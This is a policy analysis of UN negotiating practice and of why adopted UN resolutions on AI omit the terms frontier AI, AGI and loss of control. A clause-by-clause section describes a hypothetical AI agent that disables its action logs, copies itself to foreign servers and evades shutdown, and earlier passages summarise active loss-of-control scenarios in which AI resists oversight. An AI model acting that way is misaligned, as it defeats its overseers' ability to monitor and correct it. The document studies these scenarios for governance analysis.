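# The absence of frontier AI, AGI and loss-of-control terms from negotiated UN texts on AI

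## How UN texts are negotiated, and what the frontier safety terms mean

Since 2024, United Nations member states have adopted several texts on artificial intelligence (AI). They include the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation from September 2024, and the General Assembly resolution of August 2025 that set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. These texts call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and discuss the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, often use other terms: frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), artificial general intelligence or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) and loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control). None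 of these three terms appears in the negotiated texts, and observers disagree about whether that matters.

A negotiated text here means a document whose wording member states agreed or voted on. Speeches, expert reports and chairs' summaries do not count, even if they mention AGI.

A document can use both general wording about trustworthy AI and specific terms such as "loss of control". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to a "trustworthy, reliable and secure" AI ecosystem in its subtitle and has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. The use of general wording therefore does not explain why the specific terms are absent from UN texts. An explanation has to start with how the UN produces a text.

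### What a resolution is and whom it binds

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which acts mainly through resolutions. UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute for diplomats, defines a resolution as the formal expression of a UN organ's opinion or will. Apart from decisions about payments to the UN's budgets, Assembly resolutions do not bind member states. The handbook reprints a 1986 opinion from the UN's lawyers that a resolution that only recommends something does not legally bind even the states that voted for it. The Institute of International Law (1987), a learned society of jurists, concluded that the UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to make binding rules for states in their dealings with one another, though the Assembly's recommendations may help international law to develop.

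Every General Assembly resolution is a mandate for the Secretariat, the UN's civil service, and the Assembly also uses resolutions to give tasks to the bodies it creates. A line describing what a scientific panel should study therefore has force inside the UN, even though it doesn't oblige any government to act on AI.

A phrase's position in a resolution also matters. The preamble gives the background and reasons, and the numbered operative paragraphs record what the Assembly decides or asks for. The UN's *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for people who run student simulations of the UN, allows some imprecision in the preamble but asks for precision in the operative part. It also ranks the opening verbs: "requests" is neutral, "calls upon" is stronger, "urges" is stronger still, and "demands" is rare. The Assembly could record a concern about loss of control by naming it in the preamble, or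 use an operative paragraph to tell a panel to report on it.

### From zero draft to adoption

Most resolutions start with a single state, the sponsor, which writes a draft and looks for support. For some subjects the Assembly asks its president to lead the consultations instead. According to the UN's *Action Phase*, a companion guide on decision-making, the president then appoints one or more ambassadors to run the talks. When there are two, diplomats call them co-facilitators. The ambassadors gather views, write the first full text, called the zero draft, and issue numbered revisions (Rev 1, Rev 2 and so on). The Compact and the resolution on the scientific panel both followed this process.

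Negotiating a UN text can take months, as the calendar on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page shows. Consultations on the panel opened on 17 January 2025, and outside organisations could send in their views from 1 to 21 February. Papers setting out possible elements of a resolution came out on 28 February, and the zero draft on 19 March. Delegations held five readings of the zero draft between 1 April and 12 May, then three of Rev 1 before the end of May. Rev 2 followed on 4 June, Rev 3 on 24 June and Rev 4 on 17 July, six months after consultations opened.

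Two of those six months had passed before there was a zero draft. If a delegation asked for a term in January and the co-facilitators left it out, comparing the drafts would not reveal the request. A term that never reached a public draft is easy to confuse with one that negotiators struck from a draft, but the drafts alone can prove only that a term was struck.

In a reading, the chair goes slowly through the text, passage by passage. If nobody proposes a change, the passage is provisionally agreed. If delegations cannot settle a proposed change within a reasonable time, the chair puts the disputed words in square brackets and moves on. At the next reading, delegations go straight to the bracketed words. A strong convention discourages reopening anything outside the brackets, because reopening one sentence can easily lead to a long new negotiation.

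Facilitators may also circulate a compilation text, which records the changes each delegation wants. *Drafting Resolutions* illustrates the format with an invented resolution on chocolate, in which the European Union and a group of developing countries ask to delete the word "Swiss". A compilation text is much better evidence than a clean revision, because a reader who compares two successive revisions can learn that a word has been removed, but seldom who objected to it or why.

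Negotiators usually reuse "agreed language", meaning wording from an earlier UN text. *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, published by C-Fam, a conservative campaign group that follows UN social policy, explains that delegates treat such wording as unobjectionable because states have already accepted it, and that states that dislike it find it very hard to remove later. Strictly, only wording that the whole Assembly adopted by consensus counts as agreed language, and a paragraph with a formal reservation does not qualify. The UN's editors also encourage reuse for practical reasons. In a briefing for delegations, the UN (2018) advises anyone updating an earlier resolution to download the final adopted version and work from that. As a result, existing phrases tend to stay in later texts, while a term missing from the first text on a subject has to be negotiated as new wording each time.

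According to the same briefing, negotiators sometimes use vague wording on purpose, a practice called "constructive ambiguity", to make agreement possible on a sensitive point. Editors then try to preserve the vagueness in all six official languages. Vague wording in a UN text is therefore only weak evidence of carelessness.

Once the co-facilitators believe every state can accept a text, they may put it under a silence procedure, in which the text stands unless a state objects before a deadline. The Assembly introduced such a procedure for its own decisions in UN decision 74/544 (2020), when COVID-19 made meetings impracticable. The UN's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) sets out the steps. The president sends every member state a letter with the draft and a deadline at least 72 hours away. If no state objects, a second letter confirms adoption.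 If a state objects in writing, it has "broken silence". The president announces this and may send the text back for more talks, and a revised draft can go through the procedure again.

In 2020 the General Assembly used a silence procedure in place of meeting, when no vote was technically possible. Negotiators have since used the procedure to settle a draft before the Assembly acts on it. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) reported that member states received the Compact's third revision on 12 July 2024 and had until 16 July to break silence by objecting. An objection would send the text back to the co-facilitators for further consultations.

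Countries can object to a UN text over a few words. In 2020, during talks on a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, Britain wrote on behalf of India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States to oppose the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which they linked to the Chinese leadership. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* reports that the Assembly's president agreed to replace it with "the common future of present and coming generations". The new wording kept much of the plain meaning but removed the political association that the objectors cared about.

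The last step is formal adoption, by consensus or by vote. Consensus means adoption without a vote, and it requires only that no state formally objects. This gives every state something close to a veto, though the Assembly can still vote on the text if a state objects. Most questions need a simple majority, and a few, such as peace and security, need two thirds. Abstentions are not counted. A state that holds out too long may force a vote, lose it, and see the majority withdraw concessions it had already made. A recorded vote also shows how each state voted.

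A state can join a consensus and still record its doubts in an explanation of position, a short statement of how it reads the text or which parts it does not accept. These statements can also be supportive. According to the UN record, El Salvador spoke after the adoption of resolution 72/244, on a migration conference, to say it was pleased to have joined the consensus. Explanations of position are often the best public evidence of a state's reasons in a dispute over wording, because the negotiations usually take place in private.

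### Frontier AI and AGI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the fullest international account of the safety vocabulary. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and from bodies such as the UN. The report covers risks that arise "at the frontier" of the capabilities of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It takes the phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023. Companies also use the term, and in 2025 twelve published or updated "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve.

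Frontier AI in this sense is a relative term for whichever models are most capable at the moment, so a model can leave the category without changing. That works for a research report, but companies need to know whether a law covers them. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the safety report, recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power while they answer. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and keep much of its ability. A threshold based on training computation is clear, but it could therefore miss a dangerous model or continue to cover models that have become ordinary.

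AGI is harder to define. Most definitions describe AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but they differ on which tasks count and how well a system must perform. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with levels based on performance and breadth. Part of the difficulty is that AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as the safety report calls them. A system may do better than most experts on one hard task and fail at an easier one, so people can disagree about how general it is. Economists also disagree about whether AI will ever perform nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, which the report says partly explains their dispute over jobs.

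### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control in two ways. Its summary describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", a phrase carried over from the 2025 edition. Its chapter on the subject instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes cases in which people regain control but suffer severe losses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the chapter's definition because its authors take it to limit the term to catastrophic and existential risks. They base their incident response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

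Other definitions are much broader. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That could describe one misbehaving model in one company. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper adds that even a chatbot that bypasses one of its safeguards technically qualifies. These differences reflect a disagreement about what kind of problem loss of control is. Early safety writing treated it as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not, while *Signals in the Noise* treats it as a matter of degree, varying in severity and over time.

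The safety report also distinguishes between active and passive scenarios. In an active scenario, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In a passive one, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control. The report's chapter covers only active scenarios. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) challenges the idea that AI must seize control for people to lose it, arguing that disruption alone can be enough. It also criticizes earlier work for seldom defining "control".

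Experts disagree more about how likely loss of control is than about how to define it. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a sceptical review from October 2026, found only weak plausibility for such scenarios but still recommended continued monitoring and research. Governments are similarly divided. The review notes that the mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

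Official texts outside the UN use the term "loss of control" even though its definition is unsettled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear and actionable definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. It also found that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report, and that the EU code lists it as a systemic risk. The lack of an agreed definition may still make the term harder to negotiate among 193 states.

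### False matches in a word search

Searching UN texts for these terms is misleading in several ways, especially for "frontier". UN bodies use "frontier technologies" as a development term for new technologies in general, which can include gene editing and solar power as well as AI. A UN News story of March 2026, *'The world is looking to you for clarity'*, reprinted by Global Issues, calls AI as a whole "the frontier technology". Neither use refers specifically to the most capable models, as "frontier AI" does.

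Searching press reports for AGI raises a similar problem. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) summarises the closing remarks of the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, with the words "AI, or artificial general intelligence". The rest of the passage is about AI in the ordinary sense and notes that 128 delegations had raised it that year, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The phrase appears in Xinhua's paraphrase, not in the quoted remarks, and looks like a slip, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence that the Assembly discussed AGI. "General-purpose AI" can also mislead, because the term describes systems already in wide use and implies nothing about whether they match people at most tasks.

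Searches for the phrase "loss of control" can also miss relevant passages. Several of the definitions collected in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describe it as a failure of human oversight, so a UN paragraph on human oversight may express part of the idea without using the phrase. Readers have to judge from the paragraph itself how much of the idea it expresses.

### Three questions in dispute

Disagreement over the missing terms comes down to three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

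Successive drafts can show whether anyone proposed a frontier safety term and negotiators then removed it, but only if the term reached a draft. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from submissions, statements and accounts by people who were present at the negotiations.

The consensus rule may partly explain why negotiated UN texts on AI omit frontier AI, AGI and loss-of-control terms. If a single objection can block a text, cautious drafters may leave out any word likely to provoke one. But the Assembly can also vote, so it can still adopt a text containing a term that some states oppose.

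A UN panel with a mandate to study "risks" might take up loss of control without further permission, or might leave it out because the mandate does not mention it. Only the panel's work can show whether the adopted wording limits what it studies.

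## What the adopted UN texts say about AI risk

The main UN texts on civilian AI from 2024 and 2025 include three General Assembly resolutions and a much broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The United States led the talks on resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It was the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and more than 120 states backed it, according to Mishra's UN News report, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China led resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and money to develop and use AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, in March and July 2024. China's ambassador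 described the American text as "more general" than China's, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) followed on 22 September 2024, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Pact contains 56 actions on subjects from hunger to outer space, so AI is a small part of it. On 26 August 2025, Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the scientific panel and the yearly dialogue that states had promised in the Compact.

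### Eleven safety terms in three resolutions

The table shows how often eleven terms from the AI safety literature occur in the three resolutions. The counts cover titles, preambles and operative paragraphs, and include spelled-out forms such as "advanced artificial intelligence". The counts for resolution 78/265 come from A/78/L.49, the draft that the Assembly adopted.

| Term | 78/265 (March 2024) | 78/311 (July 2024) | 79/325 (August 2025) |
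|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General-purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AGI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human oversight | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the eleven terms occur, for a total of three uses. Even the word "control" is missing from all three resolutions.

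The nearest term to "frontier AI" is "advanced artificial intelligence systems", which appears at the end of paragraph 6(n) of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265. The paragraph encourages organisations that build or use AI to share information about good practice and about reducing risks. The resolution does not define "advanced". Some states already knew the expression because the G7 had welcomed guiding principles for organisations developing "advanced AI systems" in October 2023. The term adds little to the paragraph, which covers AI systems in general and includes advanced ones as an example. The paragraph also asks for sharing only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company can decline.

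Both 2024 resolutions also mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots and many general-purpose systems, in clauses on linguistic diversity that call for training data in more languages. Those clauses do not address the risks of very capable models.

The UN's Pact contains some of the listed words, but with other meanings. It calls for stronger "alignment", meaning cooperation between the UN, financial institutions and countries in conflict, whereas in AI safety the word means making a system's goals match what people intend. The Pact also contains the words "existential" and "catastrophic", in passages discussed below.

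### Where "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from

The phrase the UN uses most often, "safe, secure and trustworthy", comes from American policy. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces it to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on the development and use of AI. Three months before the order, the heads of seven large American AI companies had made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. The G20 group of large economies had already issued principles on "trustworthy AI" in 2019.

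In Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'*, American officials say that the resolution mirrors the executive order and also builds on the Bletchley Declaration. One official said that more than 120 countries had offered "thousands" of suggestions, so the final text probably differs noticeably from the first American draft.

The resolution has no equivalent to the US executive order's requirement that developers of powerful AI systems share their safety test results with the US government. It also does not use the word "frontier", whereas the Bletchley Declaration refers to risks "at the frontier" of AI.

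### What the phrase includes

In its preamble, UN General Assembly Resolution 78/265 gives one list of qualities for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, rather than defining each term separately. The systems have to be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, oriented towards sustainable development and responsible, and they have to respect human rights and international law.

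Of these qualities, "reliable" and "explainable" are closest to what an AI safety researcher would try to measure. The others mostly concern whom a system serves and how it treats them. The list does not include whether people can correct a system or switch it off. The definition presumably excludes a system that resists its operators, since such a system would not be reliable or human-centric, but a government could apply every item on the list without testing for this behaviour.

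Paragraph 2 of the resolution promotes safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems in order to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 targets for 2030. It adds that the standard for such systems should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation" and fair access to its benefits. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, this link between safety and development, along with broad support, set the resolution apart from earlier sets of AI principles. The same note points out that the resolution does not start a process for drafting a binding treaty.

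The phrase then became agreed language, and states defined it less fully as they reused it. It occurs more than twenty times in resolution 78/265. In July 2024, in resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly repeated the list of qualities but left out the last three, on privacy, sustainable development and responsibility. In resolution 79/325 the phrase occurs once, as a topic for the yearly dialogue, with no definition, so delegates have to go back to the 2024 texts to find out what it means.

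### Risk as something people cause

The preamble of resolution 78/265 has the fullest description of AI risk in the three resolutions. The UN General Assembly attributes the risks to the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems, for instance without adequate safeguards or in breach of international law. It lists the possible results: slower progress on development, wider digital divides, entrenched inequality and bias, discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, and harm to human rights, including privacy. The list ends with a greater potential risk of accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors".

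In this account, the danger starts with people who design a system badly, leave out safeguards or use it to do harm. Much of the writing on loss of control instead concerns developers who act in good faith and test their system, but still produce one that behaves in ways they did not intend. The phrase "adequate safeguards" could be read broadly enough to cover this case, because safeguards that failed were arguably inadequate. "Accidents" could cover it too. But neither term suggests that the system itself might work against the people in charge of it.

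Resolution 78/311, adopted in July, is vaguer about risk than the March resolution. It keeps the wording about improper or malicious conduct but drops the list of harms, saying only that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges". Both "could" and "potential" soften a risk that the March resolution stated directly. The July resolution is about capacity-building, so a shorter passage on risk is natural. It expresses stronger concern about the widening gap between countries in AI and about actions contrary to international law that could hinder the technology's development.

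The two 2024 texts recognise that openness carries risks. Resolution 78/311 notes the benefits of open-source software, open models and open data in spreading the gains from AI, "as well as the potential risks". Resolution 79/325 lists the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models as a topic for discussion, without mentioning risks. Open models matter for loss of control because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

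Most of the requests about risk in the operative part of resolution 78/265 come under paragraph 6, which opens with the mild verb "encourages" and allows for national priorities and circumstances. It asks states to promote testing and risk reduction before AI systems go into use (6(b)), ways for users and third parties to report flaws and incidents afterwards (6(c)), risk monitoring and management (6(e)), and investment in safeguards, including physical security and the security of the AI systems themselves (6(f)). These are ordinary AI safety tools, and a laboratory looking for signs that a model evades oversight would use most of them.

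Paragraph 5 is stronger, and is the closest the resolution comes to a red line. The Assembly "calls upon" states to refrain from using, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". This limit is based on human rights and applies to the use of such systems, not their development.

### The life cycle wording

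Both 2024 resolutions list eleven stages in the life cycle of an AI system: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly repeatedly refers to this life cycle, asking for respect for human rights, risk management and safeguards "across" or "throughout" it.

Under the UN's list of stages, a risk management clause covers an AI system from the beginning, including a model that its developer is still training or that a company uses only internally. A rule that applied only to products on sale would miss both. Safety researchers worry about these cases because a capable system could cause harm before any customer had access to it. The list also includes decommissioning, so states have at least named the point at which somebody has to turn a system off, but they have not asked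 that turning it off remain possible.

Resolution 79/325 does not contain the life cycle wording. The omission probably makes little difference to what the dialogue or the panel can discuss, because the resolution's topics for the dialogue include the development of safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and the panel's mandate covers AI as a whole.

### Two kinds of human oversight

"Human oversight" is the UN term closest in meaning to keeping AI under control, and the two resolutions that use it do so differently.

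Paragraph 6(k) of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 encourages states to promote transparency, predictability, reliability, understandability and human oversight in AI systems that "make or support decisions impacting end-users". Its examples of oversight are reviewing automated decisions, offering the option of a human decision instead, and providing redress to people whom a decision has harmed. The typical case would be someone who wants a person to review a computer's refusal of a loan or welfare payment. Such a review covers one decision, and none of the examples resembles preventing an AI agent from copying itself to another server.

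Resolution 79/325 has no such examples. Paragraph 4(f) makes "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems a topic for the dialogue, in a manner that complies with international law. The word "robust" is new, and the clause applies to AI systems in general, without the limit to decisions that affect end-users. It is broad enough to allow debate about either shutting down an uncooperative system or reviewing loan decisions, and a delegation that prefers to discuss loan decisions can cite the 2024 text as precedent for what oversight means.

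The wider clause, from 2025, is also weaker. In 2024 the UN General Assembly encouraged states to promote oversight, but in 2025 it only listed oversight as a topic for discussion, in a resolution meant to set up two bodies.

### "Opportunities, risks and impacts"

In paragraph 1(a) of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gives the scientific panel a mandate to produce scientific assessments that draw together and analyse existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The panel must deliver one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It can add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

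The phrase sets no minimum severity or likelihood for a risk. It does not separate present harms from future ones, or misuse by people from failures of the technology. Read literally, it includes loss of control, along with bias, job losses, energy use and everything else that researchers have studied, without ranking them. The word "impacts" widens the scope further because it also covers effects that are not harmful.

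The panel's mandate is limited to existing research, so it does not include testing AI models or obtaining confidential data from companies. If the published evidence on a risk is thin, the panel will still have to base its assessment on it.

The dialogue has a more detailed brief. Paragraph 4 asks governments and others to discuss AI governance to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. It lists seven topics: safe, secure and trustworthy systems; gaps in capacity; social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications; the compatibility of different countries' approaches; human rights; transparency, accountability and oversight; and open-source software, data and models. The word "including" introduces the list, so it is not exhaustive, but risk is not listed as a separate topic.

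### The limit to civilian AI

All three resolutions exclude military AI, and the exclusion became more explicit each time. Resolution 78/265 includes it in the definition, which covers AI systems "in the non-military domain". Resolution 78/311 states that it "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. Resolution 79/325 applies the exclusion to the activities of the panel and the dialogue as well as to the text.

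The Pact deals with military AI separately, under international peace and security. Action 27 commits states to continue assessing the risks and possible opportunities of military uses of AI "throughout their life cycle", and to urgently advance discussions on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Separate Assembly resolutions on military AI have gone to a vote. According to Mishra, US ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly in March 2024 that the dialogue behind resolution 78/265 could be a model for conversations about peace, security and responsible military use of AI.

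A guided missile is clearly military, but a general-purpose model is hard to classify because the same model can write advertising for a shop and analyse intelligence for an army. None of the three resolutions explains how to classify such a system. The most natural reading is that the model is within scope when it does civilian work and outside it when it does military work. A flaw that made the model hard to control would be present in both settings, but under that reading the panel could assess only its consequences in civilian use.

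### Unknown risks and existential risks

The final version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* contains the most open-ended statement about technological danger in these texts. In it, states recognise that the pace and power of emerging technologies are creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known".

The Compact's sentence on emerging technologies goes further than the 2024 resolutions in two ways. It refers to risks to humanity, whereas resolution 78/265 is mostly about harm to development, information and rights. States also admit that they do not know all of the risks, which makes it difficult to argue later that a danger is outside the Compact because nobody had named it. But the sentence covers emerging technologies in general, and does not say that the unknown risks could be severe or that AI is their most likely source. The Compact addresses AI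 in a separate section, under an objective to improve international AI governance "for the benefit of humanity".

The UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) uses much stronger words. In paragraph 2, heads of state and government declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The paragraph goes on to describe people enduring terrible suffering and a possible future of "persistent crisis and breakdown". It does not mention AI or any other particular cause, so it does not show that the UN has recognised existential risk from AI.

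In the next paragraph, the leaders present technology as a reason for hope, writing that advances in science, technology and innovation could bring a breakthrough to a better future. The UN Pact later calls for managing the risks of science and technology, and singles out how they can deepen divides, discrimination and inequality. The leaders may still have had AI in mind as one of the existential risks, since the sentence on those risks excludes nothing, but the text does not make this clear.

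The Pact's chapter on peace and security warns of the growing risk of a nuclear war "which could pose an existential threat to humanity". On biological dangers, Action 26 commits states to prepare for the release of biological agents, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. States had negotiated both subjects for decades. They did not call AI an existential threat or explicitly include accidents in a commitment on AI.

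Speakers used stronger language than the negotiated texts. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that AI poses "existential, universal challenges" when she introduced resolution 78/265, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The official summary of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, also records the word "existential". But her example was the effect of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, on political debate, so she may have meant only that the challenges were very serious.

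Vice President Kamala Harris was more specific on the same day. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* quotes her statement that governments must address the full range of risk, "from catastrophic risks to all of humanity" to harms that individuals and communities suffer, such as bias. The US government, which led the talks, was willing to speak publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, but the resolution covered only the harms to individuals and communities in any detail.

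### One loss-of-control scenario, clause by clause

Suppose that a company trains a general-purpose AI agent and uses it for internal software research long before public release. During testing, the agent sometimes turns off the logs of its actions. The company considers this a minor fault and carries on. Some weeks later, the agent copies itself onto rented servers in several countries and gets around every attempt to shut it down. The only way to stop it is to disconnect data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. Regaining control would be extremely costly, so the case meets even the stricter of the definitions that safety researchers use.

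The adopted wording covers the early part of this story fairly well. In paragraph 6(b) of resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly encourages the testing and reduction of "vulnerabilities and risks" during design and development without restricting their kind, so a test for tampering with logs fits. The clauses on risk monitoring, safeguards and the security of AI systems also fit, and the life cycle wording means that they apply even though the agent is not on sale. However, none of these clauses is specific to this danger. A government could require tests for bias and privacy, ignore tampering with logs, and still claim to have followed the paragraph.

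The resolution covers the case less well once the company has seen the warning sign. Paragraph 6(c) concerns reports from end-users and third parties, but an agent working inside one company may have no end-users or third parties. The paragraph does not call on developers to report their own incidents. Paragraph 6(n) fits the case best because it mentions advanced AI systems. It would support a warning to other laboratories, but sharing is voluntary. Californian law, by contrast, requires developers to report loss-of-control incidents. The resolution's other request to companies is that they obey applicable law and follow the UN's principles on business and human rights.

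Paragraph 5 could apply before the escape. If officials knew what the agent was doing, they could conclude that it posed undue risks to human rights and ask the company to stop using it. After the escape, the clause would help little because there is no longer a user who could comply. The oversight clause in paragraph 6(k) fits badly both before and after the escape, because the agent is not making decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and an official cannot undo its escape by reviewing a file.

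None of the three AI resolutions specifies who should act if an escaped AI agent threatens hospitals and banks in several countries. They do not call on governments to warn their neighbours, name a body to coordinate the disconnection of servers, or provide for help to countries that cannot disconnect them alone. The UN's Pact for the Future contains more general commitments: in Action 54, states promise a stronger international response to "complex global shocks", and in the annexed Declaration on Future Generations, they pledge to invest in preparing for future shocks and crises. An escaped AI agent could reasonably count as such a shock, but diplomats would have to make that argument during the crisis.

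The scientific panel could take up the case afterwards, because research on the incident would fall under the "risks and impacts" of AI and the UN General Assembly lets the panel choose the subjects of its thematic briefs. The panel would depend on what the company and outside investigators had published. The dialogue could discuss the case under "robust human oversight".

Most of these answers would change if the company had built the same agent for an army and it had escaped while doing military work. The three resolutions would not apply, and the panel and the dialogue could not take up the case. The Pact's commitment to keep assessing the risks of military AI would still apply.

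The result also differs for passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making decisions themselves. For example, a ministry might let an AI system decide benefit claims until no member of staff knows how to judge one. Paragraph 6(k) of resolution 78/265 addresses this directly by encouraging human review, human alternatives and redress, and a ministry that provided them would need to keep staff able to do the work. The paragraph covers only decisions that affect end-users, so it would not prevent a slower loss of judgment across a whole government. Still, the UN wording suits passive loss of control better than it suits the escaped agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the opposite emphasis.

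## The case that leaving the terms out is a serious omission

People who want frontier safety terms in UN texts have mostly proposed wording rather than criticised resolutions line by line. They argue that a UN body has a duty to work on a risk only if states name it, and that general words let each state interpret them as it likes. They also argue that "trustworthy" suits a product in use but fits badly with a model that becomes dangerous inside a laboratory, and that a term left out once tends to stay out because negotiators copy earlier texts.

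### From a name to a mandate

General Assembly resolutions assign work, so a risk named in one can become somebody's task. The most ambitious attempt to use this came in May 2025, when a group of experts published recommendations on AGI for the Assembly while delegations were negotiating the scientific panel's mandate. *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (Di Berardo, 2025) reports that the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly convened the group and that Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, chaired it. The council consists of the Assembly's former presidents, and the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords. The council has no part in passing texts, so a member state would have to sponsor its ideas.

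The experts' report, UNCPGA's *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), recommends a special session of the Assembly on AGI. The session would discuss a global observatory, a certification system for "safe and trustworthy" AGI, a UN convention and an international agency. The report treats AGI separately because AGI, unlike existing AI, could take harmful actions on its own, without human oversight and with irreversible effects. Putting AGI in a body's title would make it hard for that body to spend its year on other subjects.

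Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), researchers working with the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, made a more modest proposal in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They wanted the resolution on the scientific panel to specify four working groups, including one on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. They recommended that this group define risk broadly enough to include malicious use, malfunction and "loss of control". They also wanted some seats on the expert committee to go to specific kinds of specialist, such as an AI risk expert. They thought it important to define tasks before appointing anyone, because members would have other jobs.

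On this argument, naming a subject influences who joins a body, and the members then decide what it studies. The resolution that states adopted leaves it to the Panel to set up its own working groups.

The claim is false in its absolute form, though. Naming a risk may be enough to create a mandate, but it isn't necessary, because UN bodies and officials have addressed these risks without needing an Assembly resolution that uses the terms. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two days earlier the Panel had published a brief on the same danger under its general mandate. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already written to governments and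 "frontier" AI companies about "unprecedented risks", as CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that naming these subjects in a mandate would require a UN body to address them, when now it is only allowed to. The Council met on frontier AI because France held the presidency that month and chose the subject, and a later president can choose another. The Panel likewise picks the topics of its thematic briefs. If its mandate named loss of control, it would have to report on the subject even in a year when few members were interested. How much this matters depends on how the Panel acts over several years, and it has little record to judge so far. The claim about budgets is weaker still, since a term in a mandate does not by itself bring money.

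### Words that stretch

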